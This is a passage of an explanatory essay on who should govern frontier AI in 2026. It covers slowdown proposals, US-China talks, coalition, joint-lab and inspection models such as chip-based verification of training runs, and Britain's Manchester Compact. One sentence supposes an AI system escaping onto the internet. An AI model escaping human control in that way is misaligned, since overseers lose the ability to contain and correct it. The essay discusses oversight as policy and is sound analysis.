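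Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that negative forces were raising "things that won't happen", according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the calculation, this amounts to a near-zero chance of catastrophe. If that chance is zero under both policies, racing is better for anyone who prefers a democratic win, even slightly, so his conclusion follows from his premise. Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead and says his plan wouldn't sacrifice its lead. He and Trump disagree much more about how dangerous the technology is than about which country should have it.

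Trump called the push for an AI slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. Congress remained divided and took no action, as Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

Von der Leyen based her case on the companies' own warnings about models that improve themselves. If the people building the technology are clear, she told the European Parliament, "then we should be too". She also argued that Europe could gain the most from AI without developing the most advanced models, a position that favors leading in AI's use without racing to build it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, notes that she gave no date for the meeting and named no companies.

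*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports several criticisms of her. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the EU still had no answer for a system that nobody could show to be under human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, pointed out that the Commission had just worked with industry to loosen its own digital rules. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing an AI executive's slogan in an official speech.

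Crider's complaint raises the question of who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He says Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for restraint. A slowdown that kept every company in its place would benefit the leader, though OpenAI, which Karpf describes as losing to Anthropic, also supported the plan. Anthropic's interest in a slowdown is a reason to let governments write the limits, but it doesn't make the warning false.

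Amodei wants an extra year or two, but a lead of four to seven months can't provide that unless China also slows down or falls further behind. His plan therefore depends heavily on coordination with Beijing, which he lists last and expects to be difficult. Before Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping later that month, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts thought neither leader was likely to accept a slowdown.

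After dinner with Amodei on 27 September, Trump still opposed a slowdown, saying that strict rules could let China overtake the United States (Kitson, 2026, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*). Two days later, he and six AI companies signed the nonbinding White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers audits, internal controls and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

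In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on how far AI may speed up its own development, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. He wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He still rejects a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

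## Could allies, an international body or rivals together lead instead?

Other countries could share control of advanced AI with the United States and China, but no arrangement in place in December 2026 could stop a dangerous project in either country. A coalition of democracies would be the quickest to set up, but it would leave China free to carry on. International inspectors would need access to the United States and China, the two countries most able to refuse it. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2026 to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but they haven't said publicly what would count as one.

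### Who should have a say

Roughly four in five people live outside both the United States and China. About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election, less than 2% of the world's population, and Chinese citizens can't vote their rulers out. Everyone else would still be affected if AI went badly wrong, and American decisions about AI already affect people abroad. Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that the Trump administration caused a panic among AI thinkers in other countries when it cut off access to Claude Fable.

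The philosopher Robert Goodin examined the idea that people affected by a decision should have a say in it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Democracy means that a people governs itself, but that doesn't settle who belongs to the people.
2. The people can't settle it by voting, because someone would first have to decide who could vote on the question.
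3. Countries usually go by territory and history. The best justification for this is that people who live near one another tend to affect one another's interests.
4. If interests are what matter, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say, wherever they live.
5. Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. To avoid going round in a circle, the vote has to include everyone whom any of the options might affect.

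Taken literally, this principle gives almost everyone a vote on almost everything, which would require something like a world government. Goodin accepted this as the principle's logical result. Where it isn't possible, he suggested second-best remedies, such as laws limiting what a country may do to outsiders and compensation for those it harms.

Many philosophers think it goes too far to give everyone affected by a decision a vote on it. Robert Nozick gave the best-known counterexample in 1974: if four men propose to a woman, her answer will change all their lives, but that doesn't entitle them to vote on whom she marries. People affected by a decision may be owed consideration or protection but not a vote.

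Others would give a say only to people whom a decision binds, such as those who must obey a law. This works well for the marriage case, since the rejected suitors don't have to obey anyone, but badly for dangerous technology. If a laboratory in California risked a worldwide catastrophe, Kenyans could die but would have no claim to a say, because the laboratory wouldn't be giving them orders.

International bodies also pose a practical problem because they give seats to governments, and a seat for Saudi Arabia's government wouldn't necessarily give Saudi citizens a say. By V-Dem's count, 92 of 179 countries are autocracies, so a body with one seat per country could have a majority of members whose own people can't remove them.

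These objections weaken the case for a world vote on AI, but they don't show that a democracy may lead on everyone's behalf. An American election gives a president authority over Americans because they can vote him out, which Indonesians can't. The United States could argue that its leadership would be safer for Indonesians, but that argument is about results and needs evidence. The claim to lead on everyone's behalf is weakest when the leader sets rules that others must follow. If countries needed a certificate from a US-led forum to use frontier models, as Sam Altman has proposed, American decisions would come close to binding them, and even the narrower principle would give them a claim to a say in those decisions.

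### A coalition of democracies

A coalition would pool what its members already control, such as chips, chip-making machines, models and large markets, and share it with countries that accept its conditions. It would enforce those conditions mainly by denying access. Members would in principle decide together, but in practice the country with the best models would have the most influence, because it could threaten to withhold them.

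The West ran something similar during the Cold War. From around 1950 to 1994, a committee called CoCom coordinated limits on sales of sensitive technology to communist countries. It had no treaty, and each member could veto a decision. Most members were democracies, but Portugal belonged while it was still a dictatorship. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian state-owned firm, Kongsberg, broke the rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making submarine propellers, which the US feared would make Soviet submarines quieter. The sales were discovered only after an insider told CoCom.

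An AI coalition would have the same weaknesses. Each member would gain by selling what the others withheld, and shared rules would depend on each government policing its own companies. Members would also have to agree on who can join. A strict test of liberal democracy would currently exclude the United States, while a loose one might admit the United Arab Emirates, a closed autocracy that already has an agreement to buy American chips.

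American restrictions on AI models have given allies a reason to doubt that their access would last. Britain's government was already uneasy before Fable was cut off. In April 2026 its technology ministry, DSIT, issued a press release, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, which made the case on national security grounds. A coalition would be more attractive to such countries if members could challenge a decision to cut them off, for example before an independent panel. That would also reduce the leader's power, which is probably why nobody leading in AI has offered it.

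A coalition can make its own members' AI safer and can lengthen their lead over China without speeding up development. It can do little about a dangerous project in China except slow it down.

### A joint laboratory

Some researchers want countries to build the most dangerous systems together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would develop the most advanced AI while governments banned such work everywhere else. With no rival projects, nobody would have to cut corners to win a race.

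CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual example for a joint AI laboratory. Its member states pay according to national income, each has one vote in its governing council, and it publishes its results. But CERN's discoveries have little military value, and its budget of a little over a billion euros a year is far below what a leading AI company spends. Even so, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine. A joint AI laboratory would need rules for what happens to its AI model if two of its members go to war.

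Governments tried something like this with nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would have given up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and wouldn't give up its veto over punishments for violators. It rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The same disagreement about who goes first would probably arise over AI, because the leading country would have to give up its advantage before it knew whether the arrangement worked.

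A joint laboratory also concentrates power. It would remove the competition between companies and between countries, which drives the race but stops any one of them from controlling everything. Members could require several governments to approve each deployment, so that no single leader could misuse the system. If most of those governments were autocracies, this rule would protect citizens from foreign rulers better than from their own.

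### Inspectors

An inspection agency would leave development to companies and check that they obeyed agreed limits. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to make them. Its 35-member board can report violations to the UN Security Council, which decides on any sanctions. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto that decision.

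Nuclear inspections are a poor model for AI in one important respect. They fall mainly on countries that promised not to build a bomb, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only limited, voluntary inspections. An AI agency would have to inspect the two strongest countries most closely, and both could veto any punishment.

It would also need something to inspect. Uranium is a physical material that people can weigh, while anyone who obtains an AI model's parameters can copy them. The best substitute is probably the chips used to train models, since few companies can make them. Yonadav Shavit set out a scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which works roughly as follows:

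1. Governments keep track of who owns the large stocks of advanced chips.
2. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and read the records.
4. The developer must show that each fingerprint belongs to a training run it has declared, partly by letting inspectors repeat small pieces of the work.

Random sampling reduces the number of chips inspectors need to examine. Suppose a country has a million declared chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of catching the violation, because the chance of missing all 10,000 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. If the run needs only 1,000 chips, the chance of catching it with the same sample falls to 26%.

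The calculation fails for chips that inspectors don't know about. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where inspectors checked declared sites for years while the government ran a secret weapons programme. The programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places. A government can also end inspections, as North Korea did when it expelled the inspectors in 2002. The next year it left the treaty that required inspections, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

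An AI agency would also have to keep up with improving software, a problem nuclear inspectors never had. If developers learn to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, a limit that was safe when governments signed the agreement will soon be too loose. The agency would have to revise its limits often, and each revision would need a new negotiation.

### Why rivals can keep agreements

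The United States and China don't need to think well of each other for an agreement between them to hold. It can hold under three conditions, none of which concerns regime type: each side prefers mutual restraint to an unrestrained contest, can find out whether the other is cheating, and has time to respond before the other benefits from cheating.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, met all three. Each side gave up its ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country also let the other station inspectors at the gates of a missile factory for 13 years.

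The American inspectors at the Soviet factory in Votkinsk faced a problem much like one AI inspectors would face. The factory still made a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, and one of its stages looked much like a stage of a banned missile. The two governments agreed that the inspectors could X-ray missile containers as they left the plant. This let them check for the banned missile without learning the design of the permitted one.

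The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, but the United States accused Russia of violating it in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so intelligence agencies had to detect the alleged violation without them. Verification had restrained both countries for decades, but it couldn't force either to stay in the treaty when its interests changed.

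AI meets the first condition only if leaders on both sides believe that racing is dangerous. It may meet the second in part, because large data centres are easy to see from space, though satellite images don't show what they are computing. The third is the most worrying. If a forbidden project needs six months to produce a decisive advantage and inspectors visit every three, the other country will have at least three months to react, but if the project needs only two months, a country could cheat and finish between visits.

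The easiest agreements are therefore those that each side would want to keep anyway. For example, the two countries could agree to warn each other about an AI system that has escaped onto the internet, since neither gains from letting it spread.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two presidents met three times between May and November. AI came up each time:

| Meeting | What came out of it on AI | What remained open |
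|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | AI became part of the countries' strategic dialogue | Whether the new channels would achieve anything |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must tell the other |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Minimum guardrails", and people involved in major military decisions | What "minimum" means, and how the military understanding would work |

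Specialists disagreed about the first meeting. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, but contributors to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford, were less sure about the new channels.

The United States proposed the AI incident channel to China just before the September summit and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Both governments then confirmed the channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained how serious an incident must be to use it. The "super intelligence" in that title is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

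The channel also depends on what the two governments know. Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident that an American company hasn't reported, and several OpenAI accidents in 2026 took months to become known. China's deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents is much shorter, so its officials may be better able to warn Washington, if they choose to.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to go further and wanted the two countries to share ways of testing models. Sharing tests would be useful even between rivals, because a good test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons protects whoever uses it. But sharing them could also reveal what each country's models can do, which both will want to hide.

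The Shenzhen meeting produced the vaguest promises. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he wouldn't allow strong regulation to control AI. Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI security and keep the technology under human control, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. So Xi, who leads an autocracy, publicly asked for more international coordination on safety than Trump, who leads a democracy. Xi had little to lose by asking, since limits on frontier AI would mostly hold back the United States, which is ahead.

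The military understanding may matter more. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the new understanding covered all major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the American government tightened its chip controls, which now also cover chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

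Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work in practice. It would be much harder to verify than a missile treaty, because an inspector can count missiles but cannot tell from outside whether an officer thinks about each target a computer suggests or simply approves them all. For now it is a statement of intent, but it could still help if it gives officers on both sides a reason to object to a system that leaves them out. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

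### China's new organisation

China has also built its own institution. People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, and the organisation is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). At the organisation's launch, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

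The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes him as saying, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." That is a version of the affected-interests principle, applied to nations instead of people. The UN General Assembly created its own annual dialogue on AI in 2025, along with a scientific panel, but neither can bind a government.

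The organisation's stated aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, but poorer countries are probably attracted more by training and access, which the American-led plans offer on stricter conditions. Of the founders named above, only China has companies near the frontier, so it will have the most influence, much as the United States would in a coalition of democracies. Without the United States, the organisation can't set limits on the most capable models, but it could shape the rules for using AI in much of the world.

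### Middle powers and the Manchester Compact

Countries without frontier companies can still set terms if those companies need something from them. The European Union can impose its AI Act on foreign developers because they want to sell to its roughly 450 million people. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Britain offers expertise through its AI Security Institute.

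Each kind of influence has limits. A company can withhold products from a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it held back some of its new models from the EU because of uncertainty about the rules. A supplier can usually use its leverage only once, because its customers will then look for a substitute. The middle powers also depend on American models and chips, so the United States can retaliate. And a European rule protects Europeans from products sold in Europe, but not from an accident inside an American laboratory.

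Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to get round these limits by writing rules that the big powers would also sign. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the "Manchester Compact" that he proposed on 30 November. It has four parts:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
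- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's timing reflects a new worry that companies are speeding up AI development by using AI to build their next models. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute warning of this (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026).

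The independent checks would improve safety the most and will be the hardest to agree on. Britain doesn't require them at home, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces an AI law. If Britain passed a law first, it could show other countries that the law works, and it would lose less if the talks failed.

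Burnham said AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments", but the G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. It works by consensus, so any of them could block a text. So could the United States, whose president rejects global rules on AI. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek news site's summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. The most likely result is a text that everyone can sign because it leaves the checking to each country. A smaller group could then adopt stricter terms, but Britain would again be relying on a coalition, with the same weaknesses.

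### What people want

In the broadest survey on the subject, most people expected international AI laws and most expected national regulation. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including the United States and China. It found that 76% expected international laws to regulate AI, 69% expected their national government to do so, and 71% expected industry and government to share the work. People could pick more than one answer, and at least 45% must have picked both international laws and national regulation, so the seven-point gap is weak evidence that people would prefer an international body to their own government if they had to choose.

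Americans also seem to support international regulation. In a 2024 survey by the Program for Public Consultation, about three-quarters of voters, including majorities in both parties, favored an international agency to regulate large AI projects after reading arguments for and against it. The survey predates Trump's second term and his public opposition to such regulation.

People who support an agency in general may oppose it once they know the details. Neither figure measures how many Americans would still agree if Chinese officials could inspect data centres in Texas, or how many Chinese people would accept American inspectors in Shenzhen. People tend to trust their own country on AI more than they trust the EU, the United States or China, so an international body would probably need to work through national regulators to keep their support.
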